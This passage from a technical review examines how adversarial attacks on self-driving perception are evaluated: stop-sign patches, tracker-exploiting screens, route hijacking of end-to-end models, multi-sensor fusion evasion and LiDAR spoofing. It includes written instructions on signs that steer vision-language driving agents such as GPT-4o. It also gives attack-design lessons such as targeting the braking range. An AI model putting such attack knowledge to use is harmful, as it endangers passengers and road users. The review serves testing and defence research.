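| RP2 | YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 66.4% | 4.8 | 0% |
| FTE | YOLO v3 | 53.3% | 44.5% | 8.8 | 0% |
| SIB | YOLO v3 | 53.1% | 44.5% | 8.6 | 0% |
| FTE | YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 26.0% | 15.0 | 0% |
| SIB | Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0% | 5.2 | 0% |

The paper reports the third column as the attack success rate, averaged over the nine distance ranges. The fourth column averages the detection rates for an unaltered sign over the same ranges. YOLO v2 never detected an unaltered stop sign beyond 20 metres, so every frame from 45 to 20 metres counted as a success for RP2. Between 20 and 10 metres, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one. RP2's reported success rate of 71.2% was less than five percentage points above the rate at which the detector missed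 an unaltered sign.

Poor sign detection also limits what the zeros can show. When Wang and colleagues later compared the original attacks with their redesigned ones, they kept only the combinations in which the car always stopped for a normal sign. That excluded YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLO v3 at 35 mph. In those cases the car apparently ran unaltered signs too, so the results can't show whether the attacks worked.

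If ten runs produce no violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as 26%. For FTE on YOLO v5, where all three speeds are usable, the 30 runs together lower that limit to about 10%.

### Why the car still stopped

At 30 mph, the tracker must be tracking the sign by the time the car is 15 metres away, its braking distance. Between 20 and 15 metres, YOLO v3 detected a normal sign in every frame and a sign altered by the SIB attack in 90.4% of frames. The car covers those five metres in seven or eight frames. Apollo's tracker deletes a track after six consecutive misses. If each frame independently has a 9.6% chance of a miss, the chance of six in a row over that distance is about two in a million.

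SIB was much more effective at distances of 20 to 25 metres, where it cut the detection rate from 80.1% to 38.2%. But at 30 mph the car did not need to start braking that far away. A frame-level average gives a miss at that distance the same weight as a miss at 16 metres.

Earlier work is consistent with these results. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) is the source of the 98% estimate that Shen and colleagues cite for attacks on the detector alone. Shen and colleagues had also tested RP2, SIB and a third stop sign attack, ShapeShifter, at 10 to 30 mph in three versions of their own pipeline. RP2 and SIB never caused a violation. At 10 mph, ShapeShifter caused one in every run with two of the versions and in no run with the third. At 15 mph or above, it never caused one.

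Their tracker kept a sign through 40 missed frames, or two seconds. In two seconds, a car travels about nine metres at 10 mph and about 27 metres at 30 mph. ShapeShifter worked best within ten metres of the sign, so only a slow car spent long enough there for the tracker to drop the sign.

### Attacks aimed at the braking range

Wang and colleagues concluded that attack designers had been optimising for the wrong distances. An attack has to work within what they called the system-critical range, between the point where a normal sign first becomes detectable and the point where the car must brake. At 35 mph, this range ends about 20 metres before the stop line. An attack that works only at five metres is useless, because by then the car has either begun to stop or can no longer stop in time.

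This is slightly too simple, because a car can also lose track of the sign while braking. The planner that Shen and colleagues used would speed up again if the tracker dropped a stop sign before the car reached it. But the simplification is a good approximation for an attack that tries to stop the tracker from creating a track at all.

The earlier designs also gave equal weight to every apparent size of the sign. A sign looks twice as large at 20 metres as at 40, and twice as large again at 10. At constant speed, the camera records twice as many frames between 40 and 20 metres as between 20 and 10, because the car travels twice as far. A real approach therefore contains far more views of a small sign than the designers had assumed.

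After correcting for both problems, the researchers printed new signs and repeated the measurements.

| Attack and detector | Speed | Violation rate, original | Violation rate, redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

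With both corrections, the average rise is about 70 percentage points. Correcting only the sizes raised the rate by 20 points, and correcting only the range raised it by 28. The average covers only six combinations, and some were easier than others. YOLO v2 cannot detect a stop sign beyond 20 metres, and a car at 25 mph needs about ten metres to stop, so RP2 had to hide the sign for only about ten metres. The 10% for FTE on YOLO v5 is a single run, and the researchers got it only after adjusting the pattern further.

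Even so, the result shows that the original zeros apply only to the five attacks tested. The same pipeline failed in most runs against attacks designed with braking in mind. A tester who had stopped after the first experiment could easily have reported that tracking makes a car safe from altered signs.

The redesigned attacks also show that a frame-level average can rank attacks badly. The new FTE pattern hid the sign from YOLO v5 in 62.3% of frames overall, a lower rate than the original RP2 achieved on YOLO v2, yet at 35 mph the car crossed the line every time. The pattern succeeded in about 98% of frames between 35 and 20 metres, close to the threshold that Jia and colleagues had found, but it never worked between 10 and 5 metres. The dashboard test used on the four production vehicles would probably have recorded this attack as a failure, because a stop icon would have appeared before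 the car passed the sign. SysHA would also be zero, because it multiplies the success rates along the whole approach.

The redesigned FTE attack on YOLO v5 became more effective as the car went faster, the opposite of what Shen and colleagues had seen. A faster car must detect the sign from farther away, where the sign looks smaller and is easier to hide. ShapeShifter needed a slow car because it had to make the tracker drop a sign it was already tracking. Testing at only one speed could therefore favour or penalise an attack, depending on how it works.

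The original zero results do not extend to other objects either. Wang and colleagues also tested a patterned T-shirt meant to hide a pedestrian, digitally adding the pattern to real video. The published design caused collisions in about 47% of runs, and the redesigned version in about 82%.

### Braking, tracker settings and random misses

The researchers varied the tracker and the braking strength for FTE on YOLO v5 at 35 mph. *H* is the number of consecutive detections needed to create a track, and *R* is the number of consecutive misses needed to delete it.

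| Tracker | *H*, *R* | Braking | Original attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 4, 6 | 6.0 m/s² | 0% | 100% |
| Autoware.AI | 3, 5 | 6.0 m/s² | 0% | 90% |
| Research tracker | 4, 40 | 6.0 m/s² | 0% | 100% |
| Apollo | 4, 6 | 3.4 m/s² | 20% | 100% |
| Autoware.AI | 3, 5 | 3.4 m/s² | 50% | 100% |
| Research tracker | 4, 40 | 3.4 m/s² | 40% | 100% |

The original attack caused no violations in 30 runs with hard braking and 11 in 30 runs with gentle braking. The paper treats 6.0 m/s² as a car's maximum deceleration and 3.4 m/s² as a safe one. The braking distances in the main experiment match the higher figure, so its findings of no violations depend on the car braking as hard as it can. The paper's conclusion that none of the earlier attacks had any effect on driving is too strong, given its own results with gentle braking.

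Some of those 11 violations may not have been caused by the attack. Braking at 3.4 m/s², a car needs about 36 metres to stop from 35 mph, and YOLO v5 detected a normal sign in only about a quarter of frames between 40 and 35 metres. The paper doesn't give the violation rate for a normal sign with gentle braking, which is needed for comparison.

The tracker settings made no clear difference. Apollo's tracker had the fewest violations, even though it has neither a small *H*, which should help it pick up the sign sooner, nor a large *R*, which should help it hold on to the sign longer. With ten runs per setting, violation rates of 20%, 40% and 50% are too close to rank. The length of the tracker's memory may also matter little here, because the attack works mainly by delaying the first track.

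Discarding detections at random probably had a larger effect. The simulation treated each frame as a separate draw, but on a road misses tend to cluster because neighbouring frames show almost the same view. The table gives a simplified calculation for a car at 30 mph that has 10 metres, or 15 frames, in which to collect four consecutive detections. It compares independent misses with the opposite extreme, in which the sign is detected in every frame of a run or in none.

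| Share of frames missed | No track, independent misses | No track, all-or-nothing misses |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 20% |
| 50% | 63% | 50% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 90% |

Treating misses as independent understates the effect of weak attacks and overstates that of strong ones. Results on real roads would fall somewhere between the two columns, so the original attacks might cause an occasional violation and the redesigned ones might sometimes fail. Replaying the recorded detections in their original order would have preserved the clusters of misses and tested this directly.

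### Collisions and needless stops

Jia and colleagues had also found that attacks can exploit the tracker, which normally helps a car keep track of objects through a few missed frames. If an attack shifts an object's detected position for a few frames, the tracker treats the object as moving and continues to predict that movement after the detector has recovered. In their tests, attacking three frames on average was enough for a success rate of nearly 100%, compared with at most 25% for attacks aimed only at detection.

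In *ControlLoc*, presented at the computer security conference CCS in 2025, Ma, Wang and colleagues turned this into a physical attack using a screen on the back of another car. The attacked vehicle may drive into a car ahead that seems to move out of the lane, or brake for no reason when a parked car seems to move into the lane. The researchers counted collisions and unnecessary emergency stops because a stop line violation rate would capture neither.

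| Test | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded driving datasets | Tracker no longer links the real car to its track | 98.1% |
| Screen filmed on real roads | Same | 79% |
| Apollo in a simulator | Collision with the car ahead | 72.1% |
| Apollo in a simulator | Needless emergency stop | 82.9% |

The last two figures come from the paper's account of the simulator tests, but its abstract gives 72.5% for collisions and 96.3% for emergency stops. The collision rates hardly differ, but the emergency stop rates differ widely. The lower emergency stop rate is safer to use because the paper describes the runs behind it. Without an attack, Apollo had no collisions or needless stops.

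Ma and colleagues fed the simulation tracking errors based on their road recordings, much as the stop sign study did. They did not test a commercial system. In a version of Apollo that combines sensors, the attack still succeeded in 76.8% of cases when the camera was the main sensor, but when LiDAR was the main sensor, it could often correct the error.

Speed again affected the two outcomes differently. Collisions became more likely at higher speeds, because at low speed the false movement could wear off before the vehicle reached the obstacle. Needless stops became less likely, because a fast vehicle could pass the parked car before the car's track had moved into the lane. The paper also averages the two outcomes, which hides this difference and makes the overall rate depend on which speeds the testers included.

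### Driving models without a list of objects

All of these tests rely on a pipeline that detects and tracks objects. An end-to-end model may output only waypoints, the positions the car should pass through next, or a decision such as "brake". Testers can compare that output with what a human driver did on a recorded drive, which *AD$^2$* calls open-loop evaluation. The recording continues unchanged whatever the model outputs, so a small steering error can't grow or be corrected. In closed-loop evaluation, the model's output moves the car and changes the next camera image.

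Closed-loop tests often use general driving scores. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) surrounds end-to-end models with adversarial but physically plausible simulated traffic, and reports sharp falls in their driving scores and route completion rates. These measures show that a model drives worse, but not whether an attacker achieved a particular result.

*Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack called JackZebra, in which a car with a screen on its back drives ahead of the victim car and changes the displayed pattern to steer the victim towards a destination the attacker chose. The attack succeeds if the victim comes within about six metres of that destination in about ten minutes or less. In simulation, it succeeded on 34 of 39 pairs of intended and attacker-chosen routes against each of two driving models, SimLingo and TCP. It succeeded less often on longer routes. With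 one intersection, it succeeded on 12 of 13 pairs for SimLingo and all 13 for TCP, and with three intersections, on 10 of 13 for both.

This attack fails if the car crashes on the way, and most measures of bad driving would not detect a success. The hijacked car braked hard an average of 44 times, compared with 97 for an unattacked car sent along the same route. It ran no red lights, but it committed stop sign violations in two of five cases, compared with none of five without the attack. In those two cases, it stopped once behind the lead car and then followed it across the line without stopping again. A tester using the violation rate would have noticed those two cases but not that the car's destination had changed.

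The success rate also depends on how much of the attacker's route the victim must complete. When Sun and colleagues added a defence that smooths suspicious parts of the image, the attack on TCP succeeded on 9 of 14 routes, down from 13. But four of the five failures were nearly successful hijackings, in which the victim completed 98% to 99% of the attacker's route before drifting away.

A control run behind the same lead car with a blank screen would make the 34 of 39 result easier to interpret, since a driving model may tend to follow the vehicle in front. The physical test was also much narrower than the simulation. The researchers used miniature cars indoors, with a phone as the screen, and instructed the victim car to always go straight. They showed that the patterns could turn its steering left and right, but the test had no destination for it to reach.

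When a model outputs its decision in words, testers can count how often it gives the command the attacker wanted. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed signs with written instructions in front of vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. One test used DriveLM, a driving agent that questions such a model about its camera images and then chooses an action. On images that the researchers had not used to design the signs, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the attacker's command in 81.9% of cases, compared with 2.1% without a sign. For InternVL, an open model, the figures were 51.3% and 33.1%. The 51.3% overstates the attack's effect, as RP2's 71.2% on YOLO v2 does, because the model often gave the wrong command even without the attack.

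Burbano and colleagues also tried printed signs on a small robot car with another vehicle blocking its path. They describe success as making the robot drive forward and collide, but they calculated the success rates, up to 92.5% for GPT-4o, from the model's answers to photographs. The results do not show what would happen if the model answered "proceed" to one image and "stop" to the next, or whether the robot would brake before it hit the obstacle. They did run one closed-loop test, with a simulated drone.

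## When one sensor misses an object and another still sees it

Only a camera can read a stop sign, so an attack on the camera is enough to hide one. A van or a pedestrian is harder to hide, because LiDAR and radar may detect it even when the camera does not. Testers disagree about whether an attack succeeds if the camera misses the object but another sensor detects it. One published attack has a 99% success rate if a camera miss is enough and 0% if it isn't.

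### An object that camera and LiDAR both miss

Engineers often treat sensor fusion as a defence in itself because they assume an attacker cannot deceive every sensor at once. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested that assumption in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* with an attack called MSF-ADV. They slightly changed the shapes of ordinary objects, because shape affects both the camera image and the pattern of laser returns, while a sticker changes only the image.

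They tested the perception models in Apollo and Autoware.AI, then the only complete open-source driving stacks. Both were also in real use. Baidu had been running Apollo robotaxis in China for some months, and the US Department of Transportation had adopted Autoware for its own automated vehicles.

Both stacks use late fusion, with hand-written rules that combine detections from separate camera and LiDAR models, so the researchers could pair two LiDAR models with two camera models. For each pair, they digitally inserted altered objects into 100 recorded driving scenes. They placed the objects 7 metres ahead of the car, which they give as the braking distance from 25 mph. They used only scenes in which the system detected the unaltered object.

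An attack counted as successful only if both models missed the object. A late-fusion rule combines the models' outputs, so it cannot recover an object that both missed. These success rates are therefore a lower limit for any late-fusion rule.

| LiDAR model | Camera model | Traffic cone | Bench | Toy car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 5.5 | Apollo 5.5 | 100% | Not tested | 91% |
| Apollo 5.5 | YOLO v3 | Not tested | 100% | 93% |
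| Apollo 2.5 | Apollo 5.5 | 100% | Not tested | 96% |
| Apollo 2.5 | YOLO v3 | Not tested | 100% | 97% |

Random dents of similar size hid the cone in only 8% of scenes, so the high success rates come from the calculated shape rather than from damage in general. The researchers had full access to the models. A toy car designed for one pair of models fooled the other pairs about 75% of the time, but each pair shared a model with two of the other three, so this is weak evidence of how well the attack would work on a closed system.

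The choice of scenes may also have helped the attack. In the paper's tests of defences, an object counts as detected if either sensor finds it. If the researchers chose their scenes by the same rule, some scenes may contain an object that one sensor missed even without an attack.

The researchers then ran Apollo in a simulator, with a car approaching the altered cone at 30 km/h. The car hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and stopped for a normal cone in all 100. Neither the camera nor the LiDAR model detected the altered cone in any frame, so the tracker received no detections of it. But all the runs used the same cone on the same single-lane road and differed only in small timing effects, so they are closer to one scenario repeated 100 times than to 100 different tests.

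Evidence from physical tests is more limited. Cao and colleagues drove a car with a real LiDAR past a 3D-printed cube 75 centimetres wide. An older Apollo model detected the cube in 1 of 108 frames, compared with 84 of 99 for an ordinary box. UC Irvine announced that the camera had also missed the cube, but the researchers had lost access to the car and report only LiDAR results from it. They instead tested both sensors on a miniature road, where both missed an altered cone at 18 of 20 positions.

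### A patch that only the camera can see

In *Fusion Is Not Enough* (2023), Cheng, Choi and colleagues printed patterns on flat patches, which change the camera image but not the LiDAR's laser returns. They then measured whether the system combining both sensors still found the objects around the patches.

The study tested six fusion models and, for comparison, a camera-only model, BEVFormer. The models were chosen because they ranked near the top of a public leaderboard and had public code. All six fusion models combine sensor data before detecting objects. Five merge camera and LiDAR features, and PointAugmenting attaches image features to the LiDAR points. Apollo and Autoware.AI do neither, so the two studies cover different kinds of fusion and their results do not contradict each other.

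In one test, the patch lay on the road 7 metres ahead of a stationary car. The researchers measured mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses objects or detects false ones. In the other, they put a patch about one metre square on the back of a vehicle, measured the model's confidence in detecting that vehicle, and treated confidence below 0.3 as a miss.

| Model | mAP, road patch | Confidence, patch on vehicle |
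|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.824 → 0.353 | 0.712 → 0.168 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.886 → 0.553 | 0.714 → 0.219 |
| TransFusion | 0.758 → 0.759 | 0.655 → 0.070 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.807 → 0.808 | 0.658 → 0.110 |
| UVTR | 0.850 → 0.862 | 0.894 → 0.189 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.724 → 0.716 | 0.734 → 0.177 |
| BEVFormer (camera only) | 0.519 → 0.514 | 0.955 → 0.095 |

The patch on the vehicle worked against every model. Average confidence across the six fusion models fell 79%, from 0.728 to 0.156, compared with a 90% drop for the camera-only model. LiDAR gave the fusion models little protection.

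The paper reports average confidence scores but not the attack success rate, the share of frames in which the vehicle disappeared. The averages do set a minimum for that rate. If the mean is 0.156, at most 52% of the scores can be 0.3 or higher, so the models must have missed the vehicle in at least 48% of frames. The same calculation gives a minimum of 77% for TransFusion and 27% for BEVFusion-MIT.

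The road patch affected only the two BEVFusion models. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the models' image-processing network, which relates distant parts of an image to each other, so a pattern on the road can disturb the detection of a pedestrian several metres away. When the researchers retrained BEVFusion-MIT with a network that concentrates on local detail, the vulnerable areas shrank towards the objects.

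BEVFusion-PKU also shows that fusion can make a system easier to attack. Over the whole dataset, it scores 0.649 with LiDAR alone and 0.679 with both sensors, so the camera adds little accuracy. But in the road test, a patch with a pattern that only the camera could detect cut its score by more than half. The patch would not have affected a LiDAR-only version.

None of this shows that a car would crash, because the researchers did not connect any of the models to a tracker, a planner or brakes. Even in their test with printed patches, they inserted photographs into 30 recorded frames and kept the original LiDAR data. The road patch lost nearly all its effect at 10 metres, about the distance a car needs to stop from 25 mph, so it mainly threatens a car pulling away from a standstill. In simulated images, the patch on the vehicle still kept DeepInteraction's confidence down to 0.146 at 15 metres,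 roughly the braking distance from 30 mph.

A newer test seems to give the opposite result. *Agent-OBJ* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) digitally inserted artificial pedestrians into recorded scenes and adjusted their shape and clothing to make detectors miss them. When the pedestrians were adjusted against a camera detector alone, that detector missed them in 78% of cases, but a separate camera-LiDAR fusion model missed them in only 23%. The fusion model missed 20% of the artificial pedestrians even without an attack, so the attack added about three percentage points.

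The two studies differ in which model the attack was designed to fool. Cheng and colleagues changed only the camera's input, but they designed each patch against the fused output. Li and colleagues designed these pedestrians against a different, camera-only model and then checked whether the attack transferred. When they used the fusion model's output to guide the design, the fusion model missed 87% of the pedestrians. When they used both models' outputs, the fusion model missed 96% and the camera detector missed 68%, so the system with more sensors was easier to fool. An attack that does poorly against a fused system may therefore do so only because it was not designed for that system.

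Li and colleagues also list results for MSF-ADV on newer models, but those figures are unusable. They report that objects escaped the camera detector 18.6% of the time and both detectors 20.9% of the time, which is impossible because an object that escapes both also escapes the camera detector.

### How the combining rule changes the result

Late fusion needs a rule for when the sensors disagree. Suppose a camera and a LiDAR each miss a particular obstacle in 5% of frames, and an attack raises the camera's miss rate to 80% without affecting the LiDAR. Suppose also that when the lane is empty, the camera falsely detects an obstacle in 2% of frames and the LiDAR in 1%. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes for now that the two sensors' errors are independent.

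If a detection by either sensor is enough, the system misses the obstacle only when both sensors miss it:

0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04, or 4%

If both sensors must agree, the system detects the obstacle only when both detect it, so the miss rate is:

1 − (0.20 × 0.95) = 0.81, or 81%

The either-sensor rule reduces misses but increases false alarms. A false obstacle gets through if either sensor reports one, which happens in 1 − (0.98 × 0.99), or 2.98%, of frames. If both sensors must agree, the rate is 0.02 × 0.01, or 0.02%.

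| Rule | Missed, no attack | Missed, camera attacked | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either sensor is enough | 0.25% | 4% | 2.98% |
| Both must agree | 9.75% | 81% | 0.02% |
| LiDAR alone decides | 5% | 5% | 1% |

At 20 frames a second, the either-sensor rule produces a false obstacle in about 36 frames every minute, compared with about one frame every four minutes under the agreement rule. A manufacturer that wants to avoid needless braking has a reason to require agreement, but this makes the car much easier to attack through one sensor.

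The difference between the rules grows when a tracker, such as Apollo's, drops an object only after six consecutive misses. If misses are independent from frame to frame, the chance of missing the obstacle in six given frames is about four in a billion with the either-sensor rule and 28% with the agreement rule. The same camera attack could therefore endanger one car but not another that has identical sensors and uses a different rule.

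Real systems often use something between these rules. Apollo's fusion can give priority to one sensor, as it did in the *ControlLoc* tests. Other systems weight the sensors' confidence scores. In cascaded fusion, one sensor picks out regions of interest and the others examine only those regions, so they can't recover an object that the first sensor missed. Models that merge features learn how to combine the sensors during training, so there is no written rule for a tester to look up.

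### When sensors fail together

The 4% figure assumes that the LiDAR is no more likely to miss the obstacle when the camera misses it than when the camera sees it. Because the LiDAR misses the obstacle in only 5% of frames, the either-sensor rule would miss it in 5% of frames instead of 4% even if the camera also missed it in every one of those frames. The assumption matters more when both sensors are unreliable. If each sensor misses the obstacle in half of all frames, the system could miss it in anywhere from 0% to 50% of frames, and would miss it in 25% if the sensors' misses were independent.

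The LiDAR's 5% miss rate may not always apply. Fog weakens both cameras and LiDAR, and a small or distant object is harder for both to detect. An attacker can also design an object to evade both sensors, as Cao and colleagues did. In their simulation, both sensors missed the cone in every frame, so the either-sensor rule would give no protection.

*Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach to camera, LiDAR and radar together. The researchers used small boards that interfere with all three sensors. Two drones held the boards near a parked car while a test vehicle with real sensors approached it from 30 metres away to 5 metres. The researchers counted a frame as a success only if none of the three sensors' models detected the parked car.

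The attack succeeded in 90% of 351 frames. The share of frames in which LiDAR detected the car fell from 97% to 4%, while the camera's fell from 99% to 7% and radar's from 100% to zero. The few remaining detections came within 15 metres. When the researchers fed the results to Apollo's planner, the planned drive ended in a collision in both scenes they tried. As in MSF-ADV, the researchers knew the models they were attacking.

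Zhu and colleagues' tests on 100 recorded scenes show whether the sensors detect the car independently of one another. With a cruder version of the attack, LiDAR detected the car in 33% of cases, the camera in 21% and radar in 35%. If the three were independent, at least one would detect it in 1 − (0.67 × 0.79 × 0.65), or 66%, of cases, which is the figure they report. It would have been 35% if the detections overlapped completely and 89% if they never overlapped. Independence was therefore a good approximation in this experiment, though the radar signals were simulated.

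The assumption that the two models miss objects independently fails badly in one of Li and colleagues' tests. With random changes to the artificial pedestrians, the camera detector missed 14.1% of them and the fusion model missed 35.0%. If the misses were independent, about 5% of the pedestrians would have been missed by both models, but 13.9% were. The fusion model missed nearly every pedestrian that the camera detector missed, which is less surprising given that both process the same camera image.

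Fusion can also fail when every sensor records the object correctly. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, cites an attack called DejaVu that only delays data. Delaying the LiDAR by one frame cut the mean average precision (mAP) of fused 3D detection by 88.5%, because the system combined views from different moments. A test that checked only whether each sensor recorded the object would miss this failure.

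### Which sensor the system relies on

A sensor that still sees the object helps only if the system gives its data enough weight. Zhu and colleagues estimated those weights for seven fusion systems. They changed one property of the attack at a time, each of which mainly affected one sensor, and measured how far the fused confidence moved. They then scaled the results so that each system's shares add up to 1. Six of the systems were:

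| System | Type of fusion | LiDAR | Camera | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted Box Fusion | Late | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| BEVFusion | Feature-level | 0.81 | 0.19 | Not used |
| RadarNet | Feature-level | 0.90 | Not used | 0.10 |
| CRFNet | Feature-level | Not used | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| RRPN | Cascaded | Not used | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| HD-FPNet | Cascaded | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.09 |

Only the late-fusion system relied on its sensors about equally. RRPN has a camera and a radar, but the radar determines where the system looks, and an attack on the radar accounts for almost all of the effect. The number of sensors on a car is therefore a poor guide to how many an attacker must attack.

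Attacking a sensor with a small share can still disrupt a model. The camera's share in BEVFusion is only 0.19, but Cheng and colleagues' patches badly disrupted two models with that name through the camera alone. The shares compare the effects of particular attacks, so a stronger camera attack would change them.

Cheaper cars often combine cameras with radar. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) interfered with one sensor at a time in five research models, two of which detect objects. Strong blur in the front camera cut those two models' detection accuracy (mAP) by about a quarter, from 0.473 to 0.353 for CRN and from 0.363 to 0.272 for RADIANT. Deleting 70% of the radar points cut it by less than 3% in both.

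This apparent robustness to radar attacks also means that the radar was contributing little. Zhou and colleagues explain that such models usually use the camera to propose objects first, then keep only the radar points that match a proposal. This filter removes false radar echoes, but it also removes genuine echoes from objects the camera has missed, which are the ones that would matter in a camera attack.

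The mAP drop of a quarter may understate the damage, because each car in the dataset has six cameras and the researchers blurred only the front one. RADIANT's score levelled off at about 0.27 under nearly every kind of strong interference, which suggests that front-camera detection had largely failed and the remaining score came from the other cameras.

### Does a miss by one sensor count?

One argument for counting this as a successful attack is that the car has lost its redundancy. In the invented example, the either-sensor rule still catches the obstacle in 96% of frames during the attack, but its miss rate rises sixteenfold, from 0.25% to 4%. If a reflection, fog or a dirty LiDAR window then makes the remaining sensor miss the obstacle, the car has no backup. Engineers who design for rare failures have good reason to treat this loss of redundancy as a fault, even if the car stops every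 time in testing.

Some cars also have no second sensor to fall back on. Cheng and colleagues give Tesla as an example of a company that relies entirely on vision. No other sensor can replace the camera for signs and traffic lights.

Applying this view to the two studies changes little. Cao and colleagues require both sensors to miss the object, which looks too strict because it rejects a toy car that only the camera missed. But they rejected at most 9 scenes in 100, so the camera's miss rate must lie between 91% and 100% for every object and pair of models. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, the patch on the vehicle already counts as a success on the fused output. Their road patch didn't affect four of the fusion models, and there is no evidence that it would have blinded those models' cameras.

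The argument against counting a single-sensor miss as a successful attack is that passengers are affected by what the car does, not by what one network outputs. Zhu and colleagues' comparison with an earlier attack, which used a 3D-printed object on a car's roof, supports this. Under the earlier attack, the camera model missed the car in 99% of cases and the LiDAR model missed it in 49%. Radar detected it every time, so the attack success rate was 0% under the either-sensor rule. The camera result alone would have made the attack look nearly perfect, even though the system as a whole always detected the car.

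MSF-ADV meets this stricter standard because the simulated car hit the cone. But that car used only a camera and LiDAR, and a production vehicle may also have radar and a separate automatic emergency brake. Cao and colleagues reply that emergency braking is imperfect, citing a study in which the systems in popular cars failed to prevent a crash 60% of the time, but that imperfection is a reason to include emergency braking in the test.

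In Cheng and colleagues' tests, the fused models lost confidence in a vehicle even though the LiDAR data were intact and the vehicle was plainly there in the point cloud. This exposes a flaw in the usual objection to camera attacks, which is that the car also has LiDAR. The fact that another sensor still detects an object doesn't establish that the system will respond to it, so anyone who dismisses a camera attack on these grounds needs to show that the fused output survives the attack.

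Testers could avoid most of this dispute by reporting each level separately. Zhu and colleagues come closest to doing so. The other studies leave gaps:

| Test | Single sensors: object missed | Fused output | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, cone | Both sensors, 100% of scenes | Object lost under any late-fusion rule | 100 of 100 simulated runs ended in a collision |
| Cheng and colleagues, patch on vehicle | Not reported for the fusion models | Average confidence fell from 0.728 to 0.156 | Not tested |
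| Zhu and colleagues, boards held by drones | LiDAR 96%, camera 93%, radar 100% | Missed in 90% of frames | Collision in both scenes |
| Zhu and colleagues, object on roof | LiDAR 49%, camera 99%, radar 0% | Missed in 0% of cases | Not tested |
| Li and colleagues, designed against the camera | Camera 78% | Missed in 23%, or 20% without an attack | Not tested |

Separate figures are useful only if they come from the same test. Cao and colleagues got their real-car result with a cube and an older LiDAR model, and their crash result with a cone and a newer one, so the two results can't be combined as evidence of one physical attack. Cheng and colleagues could have run a LiDAR-only model on the same attacked frames to show directly how much worse the fused system did than the unattacked sensor alone.

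Researchers who report the camera and fused results separately still have to choose which one to headline. The camera result is a reasonable choice for a stop sign or a car with only cameras, because there is often little else to detect the failure. For an obstacle in front of a car with several sensors, a claim about the car's perception needs at least the fused result, and a claim about crashes needs a driving test.

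### Testing a closed car or a robotaxi

An outsider can usually find out which sensors a production vehicle has, but not how it combines their data. Cao and colleagues suggest that an attacker could buy or rent a car and reverse-engineer its software, as earlier researchers had done with Tesla's Autopilot. Cheng and colleagues add that insiders could leak the details. Instead of trying these methods, both teams assumed full knowledge of the system and tested public models.

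A black-box test could narrow down the possibilities. The tester would put a soft obstacle in front of the car in several versions, including one that cameras tend to miss and one that gives a weak laser return, and compare how often the car brakes. If it brakes reliably for every version, no single sensor's miss is enough to prevent braking under those conditions. The tester still couldn't tell whether the fusion software or a separate emergency brake stopped the car.

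A failure to brake would be harder to interpret, because the tester couldn't confirm that the camera had missed the obstacle or that the car requires its sensors to agree. Covering a sensor would more reliably make it miss the obstacle, but the car may detect the fault and disable self-driving. In later staged tests, some cars with LiDAR hit obstacles that the LiDAR should have been able to detect, and those results are ambiguous in the same way.

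Robotaxis are even harder to test. A researcher can buy a Tesla, but Waymo keeps control of its robotaxis, and a passenger can't choose the software version, repeat an approach 50 times or read the sensor data. Staging a hazard on a public street would endanger other people. A proper test would probably need the operator's cooperation, and the operator could then influence what the researchers publish.

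None of the fusion studies described here tested a working robotaxi. A published adversarial test of one may exist, but none appears to be widely known. Apollo is the closest substitute because Baidu has used it for robotaxis, but Cao and colleagues tested the public code on recorded scenes and in a simulator. Baidu's fleet may have run different software with more sensors, so the 100 simulated crashes don't give a crash rate for its taxis.

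Members of the public have interfered with working robotaxis without measuring anything. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a man in Denver who stops Waymo vehicles by pulling his car in front of them, then traps them with cones. The vehicles stay put because their software treats cones as marking a closed area. Their sensors apparently detect the cones correctly, so this is a vehicle-level effect without a sensor-level or model-level failure. It doesn't show whether a Waymo would stop for a cone that its camera had missed.

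## Spoofing tests on nine LiDAR sensors

Many LiDAR sensors are for sale, unlike robotaxis, so researchers can test them on a bench. In a spoofing test, they fire laser pulses into a sensor and record how its point cloud changes. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa et al., 2023), presented at NDSS in 2024, reports tests of nine models. The earlier studies it reviewed had each tested no more than one model, nearly always the same one, and several of their conclusions did not hold for newer sensors.

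### The sensor everyone tested

The VLP-16, a spinning LiDAR made by Velodyne, became the standard test subject after a 2017 study attacked it. Weak equipment limited early attacks. In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020), the testers could reliably inject at most 200 false points, while a car just ahead produces about 2,000. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) reported that injecting points alone never created an obstacle in Apollo, so the attack succeeded at the sensor level but not at the model level. Researchers inferred that an attacker also had to exploit a weakness in the detector by injecting a calculated pattern of points.

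Sato and colleagues used better optics and electronics to inject more than 6,000 points into the VLP-16, enough to draw a whole car. An attacker with that equipment does not need to exploit a weakness in the detector. But the VLP-16 was the only sensor on which they could draw a shape of their choosing. Earlier studies of fake objects had assumed that attackers could choose the shape, so their results may not apply to other sensors.

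### Nine sensors, seven sets of results

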